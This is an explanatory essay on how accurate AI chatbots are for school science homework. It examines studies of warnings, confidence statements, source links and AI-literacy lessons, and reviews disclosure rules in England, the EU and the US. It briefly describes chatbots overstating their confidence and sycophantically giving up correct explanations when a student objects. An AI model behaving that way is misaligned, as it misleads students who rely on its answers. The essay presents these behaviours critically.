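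Suppose an older student is about to dilute concentrated sulfuric acid and asks which liquid to pour into the other. The acid must go slowly into the water, because water poured into the acid can boil and throw acid into the student's face. The best models almost certainly get this famous example right, but suppose they answered one safety question in 1,000 wrongly and students noticed 15% of the errors. In a class of 30 who each asked one question, a student would start the experiment with an unnoticed wrong answer in about one practical in 40 (30 × 0.001 × 0.85 = 0.0255). Supervision would prevent most injuries, but few teachers would accept those odds for convenience.

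Models have more trouble with less well-known hazards. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on safety in university laboratories. GPT-4o scored highest on the text-only multiple-choice questions, at about 87%. When the models had to identify the hazards in a described experiment, none scored above 70%, and they did worse in chemistry than in biology or physics. Current models are much stronger, so these scores are out of date.

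The kind of failure may still matter, because omissions are especially hard to notice. A student who reads four real hazards sees no sign that a fifth is missing. On average, the models covered 70% of the expected points about the most common hazards but only 53% of those about improper operation. GPT-4o-mini came first partly because it wrote longer lists, and larger models from the same company overtook it when the researchers fixed the number of hazards.

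Schools also already have access to checked answers about safety in practical science. CLEAPSS advises British schools on practical science, and its *How to do a risk assessment* explains that the law requires employers to give teachers risk assessments and safety advice. CLEAPSS supplies model assessments to its members, and STEM Learning notes that the education department, the school inspectors and the Health and Safety Executive recognise CLEAPSS guidance. Guidance from HIAS, Hampshire's advisory service for schools, adds that science teachers and technicians have a legal duty to take every reasonable precaution. Students therefore have a better source than a chatbot, and someone is answerable for it. They shouldn't act on a chatbot's safety answer until a teacher has checked it, however accurate the chatbot is.

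### Where a teacher's review is worth its cost

Teachers can't review everything, so it helps to estimate when a review saves more time than it takes. Let *N* be the number of students who ask a question, *e* the error rate, *u* the share of errors that students miss, *r* the share of those that the review catches, *H* the minutes of a student's time that an unnoticed error costs, and *C* the minutes the review takes. If a teacher's minute and a student's minute count equally, review is worthwhile when

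*N* × *e* × *u* × *r* × *H* > *C*

Suppose a teacher spends one minute reviewing one student's answer, the error rate is 2%, students miss 85% of errors and the teacher catches 90% of those. The review saves time overall only if an unnoticed error would waste more than about 65 minutes of the student's time. Few homework errors waste that much, so checking every answer individually is a poor use of time.

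The result changes if all 30 students have the same question. The teacher can put it to the chatbot before setting the homework and warn the class about any mistake. This catches only errors that the chatbot tends to repeat, so suppose *r* falls to 45%. The review is then worthwhile if an error sets each affected student back by more than about 4.4 minutes. A wrong explanation of the seasons that lasts until the exam would easily do that, unlike a slightly clumsy definition.

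Topics with common misconceptions deserve the most attention, because *e* and *u* may both be higher there. With an error rate of 6% and 95% of errors missed, reviewing even a single student's answer saves time on average if an error would waste more than about 20 minutes. Teachers are also well placed to help with these topics. In the study of 181 teachers, those who were better at predicting their students' wrong answers helped them learn the most. A teacher with ten minutes before a unit on the seasons could ask the chatbot the week's questions, challenge its correct replies with common student mistakes, and see whether it changes its answers.

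## Whether warnings and stated confidence help students

Teachers can check only a few of the answers students read, so suppliers show students messages that are meant to make them careful. There are four main kinds. With the question about winter, a student might see:

- *A standing notice.* The line "AI can make mistakes" stays under the chat, whatever the question.
- *Doubt on every answer.* Each reply opens with "I'm not certain, but", even when it explains the tilt correctly.
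- *Doubt on doubtful answers.* The chatbot explains the tilt plainly and hedges only on a detail it may well get wrong, such as the Sun's height at noon in the student's town.
- *Sources.* The reply links to a page about the seasons.

A useful warning or confidence statement makes students accept fewer wrong answers without making them reject right ones. Experiments need to include both right and wrong answers, because a message that made students distrust every answer would seem to work if all the answers were wrong.

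### Why the same warning on every answer can't single out a wrong one

Suppose a chatbot gets 2% of answers wrong and every reply carries the same notice. The chance that a particular reply is wrong is 2% before the student reads the notice and 2% afterwards. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

P(wrong | notice) = P(notice | wrong) × P(wrong) / P(notice) = 1 × 0.02 / 1 = 0.02

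When a chatbot expresses doubt in every reply, students can't use that doubt to decide which answers to check. Similarly, a weather forecaster who wrote "it may rain" every day would never be wrong, but nobody could use the forecast to decide when to take an umbrella.

The notice can still inform a student who thought chatbots were never wrong, but only the first time they read it. They can't tell from it whether the error rate is 2% or 20%.

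If a notice only makes students warier of every answer, they will reject many more right answers than wrong ones. Suppose 2% of the answers students accept are wrong, and the notice leads them to reject one in ten of the answers they would otherwise have accepted. Out of 1,000 such answers, they would reject 2 wrong ones and 98 right ones. The notice would then do more good than harm only if accepting a wrong answer is more than 49 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. At an error rate of 20%, that threshold falls to four times.

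The harm from rejecting a right answer depends on what the student does next. Looking the answer up in a textbook takes a minute or two, but a student who falls back on their own idea may answer wrongly. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analyses students' conversations with ChatGPT while they solved quiz problems. Students ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly in 14.6% of attempts, compared with 4.1% in which they followed an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer.

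If a warning led students to check answers rather than just doubt them, it could help them reject wrong answers without also rejecting right ones.

### Experiments with standing notices

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a notice much like the one shown under real ChatGPT conversations: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." They gave 186 medical students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, a message attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other. Students switched diagnoses 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it.

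The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Within its margin of error, the notice could have lowered switching to roughly 8% or raised it to roughly 32%. The cases were also deliberately ambiguous, so the trial shows whether students followed ChatGPT less, but not whether they avoided its mistakes. Kıyak and colleagues think the notice made no difference because these students already gave ChatGPT's advice little weight. Younger students who trust chatbots more might react differently, although the middle school girls who had just heard that ChatGPT can be biased still accepted most of its wrong answers.

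The best experiment with school students comes from mathematics. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief studied 252 seventh-graders at a school in Tokyo. The students practised solving pairs of linear equations with a tutoring program in which a cartoon fox called Maddox gave hints and feedback. The researchers randomly picked twelve students in each of seven classes to see a pop-up that began "Maddox can make mistakes" and told them to think critically about his guidance. The others saw "Please read Maddox's messages carefully!" Each pop-up appeared three times.

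Students who saw the warning asked for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many errors they made or how long they took.

This shows that a short warning can change what 12- and 13-year-olds do, but it doesn't show that they became better at noticing errors. Maddox made no errors, because the researchers had written all of his hints and feedback in advance. The warned students also asked for more hints from a source they had just heard might be wrong, which isn't the same as checking those hints. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that the students may have wanted Maddox to clarify his feedback, or that the warning made them less sure of themselves.

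The experiment also provides no evidence of an effect on learning, because class cancellations kept many students from taking the final test and the researchers don't report its results. The evidence for the extra hints is only moderately strong. A difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, and the researchers compared three outcomes, which made it more likely that at least one would differ by chance.

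The study provides a little evidence about whether a warning can do harm. Since Maddox was always right, students who stopped believing him should have made more errors. Warned students made only slightly more, 0.49 per step against 0.46, and that difference could easily be chance.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) measured both overreliance and the rejection of good advice. They had 400 adults answer each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o that could be good or bad, and then answer again. Some saw a disclaimer that encouraged them to verify the advice. The disclaimer helped people tell good advice from bad on logic questions from an American law school admission test, but not when they estimated the number of beans in a jar from photographs.

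The difference between the tasks probably matters, because a logic question contains everything the reader needs to check the advice, while a photograph of a jar of beans shows only some of the beans. If so, a warning should help more with a calculation that a student can redo than with an explanation of the seasons that the student can't yet judge.

Other studies disagree about whether notices help. Bo and colleagues cite a classroom study in which a disclaimer reduced students' overreliance on wrong guidance. But *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of experiments on how people use AI advice, found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Describing where a system tends to fail looked more promising, and in one reviewed study it helped people find errors in three kinds of task.

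This kind of description avoids the problem with identical warnings because it applies to only some questions. A student who knows that Llama 3.1 8b is weak on the Earth's place in the universe can check its answer about winter and spend less time on its answer about engineering design. Blanchard and colleagues caution that none of the studies compared risky topics with safe ones in the same experiment.

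Notices may also lose their effect when students see the same line under every chat for months. Most experiments last one session, which is too short to test this. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) found disclaimers ineffective, but it was a small study in which 52 mostly young and well-educated people rated their own trust in AI answers. It calls for research on whether people stop noticing disclaimers.

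### Doubt on every answer

Students can overlook a warning at the bottom of the screen more easily than doubt expressed in the reply itself. Li and colleagues gave people learning a technical subject a chatbot that expressed uncertainty in every reply. The learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed.

The researchers conclude that designers need to make the chatbot's expressions of doubt more credible and keep learners engaged when they stop using it. Learners who give up on a hedging chatbot may learn more than before if they open the textbook. If they guess instead, they lose the benefit of its explanations, and an ordinary chatbot gives far more correct explanations than wrong ones.

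*Towards the effective and responsible use of imperfect NLP-generated learning content* (Li, 2025) describes this research as work with adult learners. Children may have fewer other ways to get unstuck, so losing the chatbot could be worse for them than for adults.

### Doubt only on doubtful answers

Unlike a constant warning, doubt expressed only about some answers can help people tell which ones are likely to be wrong, provided that the system's confidence tends to be lower for wrong answers and people understand the doubt it expresses. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested both conditions with 301 American adults. Each person read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old. They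 got only 50% to 63% of the questions right because the researchers chose questions across the whole range of the models' confidence.

The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). People who read the models' ordinary explanations did worse, at 0.59 to 0.60. The explanations conveyed little of the useful information about errors that the probabilities contained.

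In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of their internal confidence. People's estimates followed these words closely. When the researchers looked only at the cases where the words happened to match the model's confidence, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, however. Most knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they changed the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A student who learns that an answer is doubtful also needs somewhere to look for the right one.

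Telling a model to sound unsure can also introduce errors into its explanation. One question asks what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity. When the researchers told it to express low confidence, it gave the same answer but justified the low confidence by saying that the carts "may not necessarily have the same direction", which is impossible for carts that are stuck together.

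### How badly placed doubt makes matters worse

The same experiment suggests that expressing doubt at random is worse than expressing none. Across all cases where the wording was unrelated to the model's confidence, people's AUROC was 0.54 for long answers and 0.57 for answers with no explanation, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for ordinary explanations. This is weak evidence, because the gap is small and different people took part in the two experiments. But one would expect this result, since people took the wording seriously even though it carried no information about the model's confidence.

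Badly placed warnings can also do harm because students may assume that answers without a warning are safe. Suppose a chatbot gets 8 of 100 answers wrong, and checking a wrong answer always reveals the error. A student checks 30 answers at random if there are no warnings, but only the marked answers if there are.

| Answers marked as doubtful | Answers checked | Errors found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
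| None | 30 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 20, of which 6 are wrong | 20 | 6 | 2 |
| 20 chosen at random | 20 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 20, of which 1 is wrong | 20 | 1 | 7 |

With the good signal in the second row, the student saves time and catches most of the errors. The signals in the last two rows leave the student worse off than having no signal. The last row could describe a model that hedges on obscure facts, even though it gets them right, and confidently repeats popular misconceptions.

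Poor calibration causes harm in a similar way when a chatbot states its confidence as a number. If a student checks only answers with a stated confidence below 90%, and the chatbot states 95% for answers that are right 75% of the time, the student checks none of those answers and a quarter of them are wrong. In Shen's test on school science questions, Llama 3.1 8B was nearly this overconfident.

Even a decent warning system gives many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a chatbot gets 20 of 1,000 answers wrong, and marks 70% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones as doubtful, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. It marks 210 answers, of which 14 are wrong and 196 are right. A student who checks all 210 finds 14 errors, while checking 210 at random would find about four. But 14 of every 15 marked answers are right, and a student who notices this may stop checking them.

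According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), models' AUROC on factual questions usually falls between 0.70 and 0.85, so this example is realistic. The paper estimates that a model would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. Marking those answers as doubtful does less harm than withholding them, because the student can still read and check them.

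The way a model expresses doubt also matters. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, highlighting the words the model was uncertain about affected reliance less than the disclaimer did, and people liked the advice less. A model's uncertainty can be about whether to write "tilted" or "inclined" rather than about the explanation, so a highlighted word doesn't necessarily mark a doubtful fact. Researchers writing for AIhub report that models also don't consistently use the same word, such as "likely", for the same probability, even when they reason step by step.

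### Sources to check

Links can help with the problem Steyvers's participants had, because a doubtful reader can use them to check the answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 adults difficult factual questions with answers from an invented AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links, both or neither. The table gives the share of Theta's answers that people adopted as their own.

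| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

(People accepted bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources without an explanation made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as a useful message should. Homework replies nearly always include an explanation, so students should be judged by comparing the second and fourth rows. In that comparison, adding sources made people accept wrong answers less often, by about 6 percentage points, and right answers more often, by about 2 points.

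The effect is modest partly because 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked on its sources gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. People who click may be more careful anyway, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the links.

These links were also better than students can count on, since they led to real pages, most of them accurate and relevant. Kim and colleagues warn that poor sources could do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy. Some participants treated the mere presence of links as a sign of quality.

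### Shorter answers

Suppliers can also change the length of the reply. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none, but the extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, about the length of a normal chatbot paragraph.

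Li and colleagues found that a less wordy chatbot made learners better at detecting logical errors but didn't lead them to consult other resources more.

Readers can find errors of logic without outside knowledge. A reply might claim that winter comes when the Earth is farther from the Sun and then mention that Australia has summer at the same time. The second statement contradicts the first, and a student is more likely to notice this if the two are side by side than if 100 words separate them. Kim's participants accepted 83% of wrong answers when the explanations were consistent and 70% when they were contradictory. Several participants noticed that Theta's own population figures didn't support its claim about Brazil's share of South America.

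A false statement is as hard to spot in a short answer as in a long one if nothing else in the reply contradicts it. Cutting the explanation may also remove what the student needed to learn, so a short reply with more detail on request might be a sensible compromise.

### Lessons that show students AI errors

Many schools now try to teach students to be cautious with chatbots. Gecker and Bynum report that a new course for middle and high school students in Charleston uses examples such as made-up studies and advises students to verify any factual information from a chatbot. Utah's AI education specialist led training for more than 7,000 teachers in a year, almost a third of the state's total. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an earlier pilot lesson that let 30 high school students discover ChatGPT's limits for themselves.

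In *What if AI Gets it Wrong?*, Bennett and Royce (2026) outline three lessons for science classes. In the first, students compare an AI explanation of global warming with real climate data and look for what it leaves out, such as the heat that oceans absorb. In the second, they mark where a simple account of one gene determining one trait fails. In the third, they invent a situation in which the usual equations for a thrown ball would fail, such as a light object in a strong wind, and test it with simulations and video.

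These are good science lessons, but most of the AI replies in them are simplifications with unstated assumptions. A student who learns to ask "does this ignore air resistance?" may be no better at catching a plain falsehood about the seasons. Bennett and Royce don't report measuring whether students detected more errors afterwards.

Two other studies did measure what students do after instruction. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly divided 36 Estonian students in their last year of school into two groups. One group read about how ChatGPT works and where it fails, with screenshots of its errors. The other read only a short introduction. All the students then saw ChatGPT's solutions to eight mathematics puzzles, half of which were wrong, and decided whether to use each one.

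Students who had read about the errors accepted 49% of the wrong solutions, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. They also rejected 37% of the right solutions, compared with 19%, a statistically significant difference. If these figures applied to a chatbot with a 2% error rate, then for every 1,000 answers, the text would save students from accepting one or two wrong ones and make them reject more than 170 additional right ones. The sample is far too small to take the numbers literally, and Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which a short text did reduce overreliance. Still, their result suggests that lessons that teach only suspicion may lead students to reject right answers.

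Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, had better results with a longer lesson and science problems. At a French school, 76 students aged 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. They discussed faults in AI replies and practised judging replies and improving their questions. Two days later, they and 40 students who hadn't attended solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. For each problem, the researchers suggested a question to ask the chatbot. Half of these questions left out important details, so the replies were likely to be vague or incomplete.

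Students from the workshop were better at judging whether replies were correct. After using a poor suggested question, they asked a follow-up 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other group. Their final answers scored slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 against 10.3. They used the good suggested questions almost as often as the other group, so they didn't seem to have become suspicious of everything.

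The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 students attended the workshop but missed the test, and if they were weaker on average, their absence would have made the workshop look more effective than it was. Clerc and colleagues also didn't measure whether students checked facts against other sources, which students need to do to catch a false reply that is complete and fluent.

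Practice may explain why this lesson did better than the Estonian text. Clerc's students spent two hours learning to judge replies, while Puppart and Aru's students read a text for about four minutes. The subjects, ages and tests also differed, so the reason is uncertain. Neither study shows how long the effects of a lesson last. The Estonian students saw the wrong solutions minutes after reading the text, and the French students took their test two days after the workshop.

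## What suppliers must disclose about accuracy, and what they publish

A teacher can warn a class that a chatbot makes mistakes, but can't say how often unless somebody has measured it. The supplier is best placed to measure this, because it knows which model the product runs and can test each new version before students use it. Neither England's standards for AI products in schools nor the European Union's AI Act requires the supplier of an ordinary homework chatbot to publish the result. In the United States, the main check is a general ban on deceptive claims, which applies once a supplier makes one.

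### England: evidence for whatever a supplier claims

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets product safety standards for companies that supply AI tools to schools and colleges. Third Space Learning's *DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards*, a guide by a tutoring company, counts 13 of them. The department published the first version in January 2025 and added standards on topics such as cognitive development a year later. The standards are guidance, so most of the document describes what suppliers "should" do or what the department "expects". They also have little influence over a general chatbot that a student uses at home on their own phone, since no school chose or bought it.

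Under the first standard, suppliers should state what a product is for, including its subject and the age of the learners, and update this when new features change how people can use the product. A label such as "chemistry, ages 14 to 16" helps a teacher judge whether the answers are likely to fit the course, but not whether they are true.

Under the same standard, suppliers should not exaggerate what their tools can do, and should support any claims with "robust and transparent evidence", a phrase the department doesn't define. A supplier that advertises "98% accurate" would presumably have to show the test behind the number, but this requirement doesn't call for evidence of accuracy from a supplier that makes no claim about it.

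The standard can be read more strictly, because it also says suppliers should provide enough evidence that a product satisfies its stated purpose. One purpose they can choose is a digital assistant that answers questions and guides learners through tasks. A chatbot that gets a fifth of its answers wrong would not seem to satisfy that purpose, so a school could reasonably ask for test results. However, the supplier could respond with a trial of student satisfaction and claim to have met the standard.

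None of the 13 standards asks for an accuracy figure. Some of the others do touch on accuracy:

- *Testing.* Suppliers should test with a realistic range of users and uses, and the product should "consistently perform as intended". They should also test new models before release, but the stated aim of that test is "safety compliance".
- *Monitoring.* Products for learners should log every prompt and response, which is the raw material for an error count. The regular reports to teachers cover how long students use the product, how emotionally engaged they are and how often they ask it to do their thinking. They don't have to cover wrong answers.
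- *Manipulation.* Products should avoid sycophancy and "absolute, or unjustified confidence".

The last of these comes closest to a rule about calibration. Llama 3.1 8B would seem to break it, since the model's stated confidence on school science questions was well above its 76% accuracy. The rule is less clear for a chatbot that is right 98% of the time and sounds certain every time. The department sets no measure, so a supplier and a school could reasonably disagree about whether that chatbot complies. The department's example of sycophancy is praise for a "brilliant idea", which does less damage in science than giving up a correct explanation because a student objected. Both are sycophancy, but a supplier that tested only for flattery would not find out whether its chatbot abandons correct explanations.

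Under another standard, products should avoid sentences with "I", such as "I think", to keep children from treating software as a person. A tutor that follows this standard can't express doubt by writing "I'm not sure about the Sun's height at noon". It would need to write something like "this figure may be wrong, so check it against an almanac", which is probably better advice.

### Hints instead of answers

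The standard on cognitive development has the largest effect on what students read. Products for learners should not give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples by default. They should start with hints, ask the student to try a first step, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. Students should need a teacher's approval, or face some other obstacle, before switching to a mode that gives solutions more freely. The department allows exceptions in specific cases, such as a review of earlier work.

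The department wants to stop students from having a machine think for them, but the rule should also change the errors they see. A short hint contains fewer statements than a full explanation, so there is less to get wrong. A student who has already tried the question can also compare the reply with their own answer.

A hint can mislead a student without containing a false statement. For example, "Think about how far the Earth is from the Sun in January" would send a student towards the common mistake that winter happens because the Earth is farther from the Sun. The tutor also has to judge the student's attempt before it can choose the next hint, and judging an attempt may be harder than answering the question. In the German statistics exam, GPT-4's feedback on wrong answers was faulty about four times as often as its feedback on right ones.

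This makes the usual test scores less useful for such products, because benchmarks mostly score final answers and a tutor that complies with the standard seldom gives them. Its supplier would need to test whether the tutor's hints lead students in the right direction and whether it recognises a correct attempt. A high score for the underlying model is only weak evidence that the tutor does these things well.

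### Who checks

Suppliers mostly report on themselves. Teachmate (2026), whose platform for teachers has more than 380,000 users, published a table of how it meets each new standard. Two of its executives had helped the department draft the standards. Oak National Academy provides lesson materials and an AI lesson assistant. Urquhart argues on its behalf, in *How our AI tools exceed the DfE’s latest safety standards*, that its tools do more than the standards require. Both companies' tools are for teachers, who can check an answer before a class sees it.

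The EDDS Institute, which has audited ten education technology platforms, told a parliamentary committee that the present approach relies on documents and doesn't test whether systems operate safely in real conditions. It wants independent audits and a standard format for disclosing risks. The institute has an interest in recommending audits because it carries them out, but its criticism is valid for accuracy. A supplier can truthfully write "we test our product regularly" in a compliance table whether the tests find 2% of answers wrong or 20%.

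The Department for Education plans to run a certification scheme for education technology, and taking part could become a legal requirement if too few companies volunteer (Lucas, 2026, *Ed tech certification scheme*). The proposals, which went out for consultation on 10 November, cover AI tutoring tools (Tes, 2026, *DfE sets out edtech safety standards*). To be certified, a product would have to meet safety requirements, such as limiting the risk of emotional or developmental harm. The certificate would not show that a tool's science answers are accurate unless the final scheme treats wrong answers as a safety matter, though a teacher might assume that it does.

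### European Union: a duty that depends on grades

Article 15 of the AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, requires suppliers of *high-risk* systems to declare "the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use. A system is high-risk if the Act lists its use as one that can seriously harm people's safety or rights. The list includes several uses in education.

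The duty was due to begin in August 2026. Shortly before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to delay the duty until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including those in education.

Whether a tutor counts as high-risk depends mainly on what happens to its output. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a page of examples on its AI Act help site, includes these:

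| Tool | What happens to its output | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Grading system for tests and quizzes | Counts towards a final grade | Yes |
| Learning assistant that writes a report after each unit | Teacher uses the report when deciding grades | Yes |
| Companion for students with dyslexia, autism or ADHD | Teacher uses it to adjust lessons, not grades | No |
| Language app that students choose to use | Student gets instant corrections and no certificate | No |
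| Calculator that averages marks by fixed weights | Teacher uses the average for the final grade | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |

A chatbot that only answers science questions isn't among the examples, but it seems most similar to the language app. It doesn't grade students, so its supplier probably has no duty to declare its accuracy. This seems to be true even if the school chose the product, since the companion for students with dyslexia isn't covered even though a teacher uses its output.

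Suppose the supplier then adds a report for the teacher at the end of the unit on the seasons, with a suggested grade and a list of each student's weak points. If teachers are meant to use the report for the end-of-term grade, the tutor now resembles the second example and falls within scope, even if the explanations students read have not changed.

This distinction makes sense for the harm the Act is meant to prevent. A wrong grade can affect a student's admission to a course, and the student may be unable to contest it, while one wrong explanation of winter usually loses the student a mark. But a popular tutor can give the same wrong explanation to thousands of students, and the Act's list has no category for harm that is small for each student but large in total.

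The examples also depend on what a system is *intended* for, and the supplier decides how to describe that. A supplier that wants to avoid the duty might be able to write in its terms that teachers must not use the reports for grading, even though some teachers would use them that way anyway.

Even when the Act covers a system, the accuracy figure its supplier declares may not be the one a student needs. A grading system's accuracy is how often it gives the right grade. An AI tutor could grade quizzes almost perfectly against an answer key and still explain the seasons badly, and it isn't clear that the supplier would have to report the poor explanations. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum percentage. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Until those exist, two suppliers could report figures that can't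 be compared. The instructions containing these figures also go to the school, so students might never see them.

### "You are talking to an AI"

Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has required suppliers of homework chatbots to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious from the context. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a guide by the law firm Goodwin, explains that the duty applies whatever the system's risk class, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duty also covers companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*.

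Lawmakers gave suppliers of older systems until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated text and images. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that this extra time does not apply to the duty to inform users.

A 13-year-old who opens ChatGPT knows that it is AI, so the duty to disclose this adds little there. It may matter more for a tutor with a cartoon face and a human name. In both cases, the disclosure has the weakness of any fixed notice, because it stays the same whatever the system's error rate.

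### United States: accuracy claims that regulators challenged

Many American states have issued guidance on AI in schools, but it mostly advises schools and districts on how to use AI and gives states little power over what suppliers publish. Consumer law has more force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices by most kinds of business, and in 2025 it used this power in a case about a single accuracy figure.

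Workado sold a program meant to detect whether a person or an AI system had written a text. According to the Federal Register (2025), the company claimed over 98% accuracy across all types of AI-generated text. The FTC's complaint cited independent testing that found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, little better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

The FTC alleged that Workado had trained or adapted the model behind its detector to classify only academic writing, but advertised the detector for everyday material such as blog posts. If so, the detector may have been much more accurate on academic text, though the FTC's announcement includes no accuracy figure for such text.

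A tutoring company could make the same kind of mistake with a real test result. If its product scored 98% on typed recall questions, it would be misleading to advertise "98% accurate on science homework" to students who mostly send photographs of circuit diagrams.

The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC approved the final order unanimously. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* gives the date as 28 August 2025. Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. It must keep that evidence, email customers about the settlement and file compliance reports for four years. Each breach of a final order can cost up to $53,088.

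The order's wording about timing would matter for chatbots because their suppliers change models often. If a company replaces a model but still advertises the old model's score, its evidence is for a different product. The order binds only Workado, but it gives other companies a good idea of what the FTC would expect.

An earlier case in Texas involved a much bolder claim by Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarises patients' records for hospitals. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company claimed a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe" one below 1 in 100,000, which is the same number.

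A severe error rate below 1 in 100,000 is very hard to establish. By the rule of three, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to claim that rate with 95% confidence. The Texas Attorney General concluded that Pieces's figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and paid no money under the settlement, which WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) dates to September 2024.

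Pieces' settlement went further than Workado's. The company agreed to disclose how accurate its products are and to make sure hospital staff understand how much to rely on them. There seems to be no similar settlement with a supplier of AI tutors for schools, but a school could ask for the same two commitments in a contract.

Cases like these may discourage honest suppliers from publishing accuracy figures. A regulator can test a claim of "96% on 1,000 questions" much more easily than one of "accurate, personalised help", so a company's lawyers may decide it is safer to publish no number. This is a drawback of a rule that only punishes false claims, and the obvious remedy is to require a figure from every supplier, as the AI Act will for grading tools. Without such a requirement, schools can put some pressure on suppliers by preferring those that publish their tests.

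### What suppliers publish

Suppliers publish some figures voluntarily. The table gives four examples of public statements about ChatGPT and an AI tutor that Google and the maths platform Eedi tried in British schools. These examples don't cover the whole market, and other suppliers may publish more.

| Statement | Figure | Test set | Date | Model version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice under ChatGPT conversations ("ChatGPT can make mistakes") | No | No | No | No |
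| OpenAI on the default model for free ChatGPT accounts | 62% fewer answers with a factual error than the previous model | Financial, medical and legal prompts | 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| OpenAI on an older, smaller model | 22% right, 26% wrong, 52% declined | SimpleQA, short factual questions | 2025 | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
| Google and Eedi on their tutor | Factual errors in 0.1% of messages | 3,617 messages drafted for students aged 13 to 15 | May and June 2025 | LearnLM, based on Gemini 2.0 Flash |

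The notice is the only one of the four statements that students see without looking for it, and it includes none of the four details. The other three include all four details, although the companies have no duty to publish them. But none of these three statements covers school science.

The figure for Luna is also a comparison, so it doesn't give an error rate on its own. If the previous model made a factual error in 10% of its answers, Luna would make one in 3.8%. If the old rate was 1%, the new one would be about 0.4%. Both would be a 62% reduction, but a student asking 25 questions a week would get about one wrong answer a week at the 3.8% rate and one every ten weeks at the 0.4% rate.

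OpenAI reports its SimpleQA result in a more useful form, separating wrong answers from declined ones, but the test's questions are much more obscure than homework questions.

Google and Eedi's figure is the only one from real work with school students, but it is also the easiest to misread. A supplier could advertise "99.9% accurate" and cite this trial, although the messages were mostly short mathematics hints and the model had the correct answers. The published report includes these conditions, so a teacher who reads it can see how little the 0.1% error rate applies to a chatbot that answers science questions on its own.

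A model's accuracy scores don't carry over directly to a tutor that another company builds on it, because the tutor's own instructions and course material change the answers students read. The Department for Education accepts that some of its standards depend on companies further up the supply chain, but it holds the supplier that deals with the school responsible for assuring that those standards are met. For accuracy, that would mean testing the tutor itself, with the settings students will use.

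## What an accuracy report should tell teachers and students

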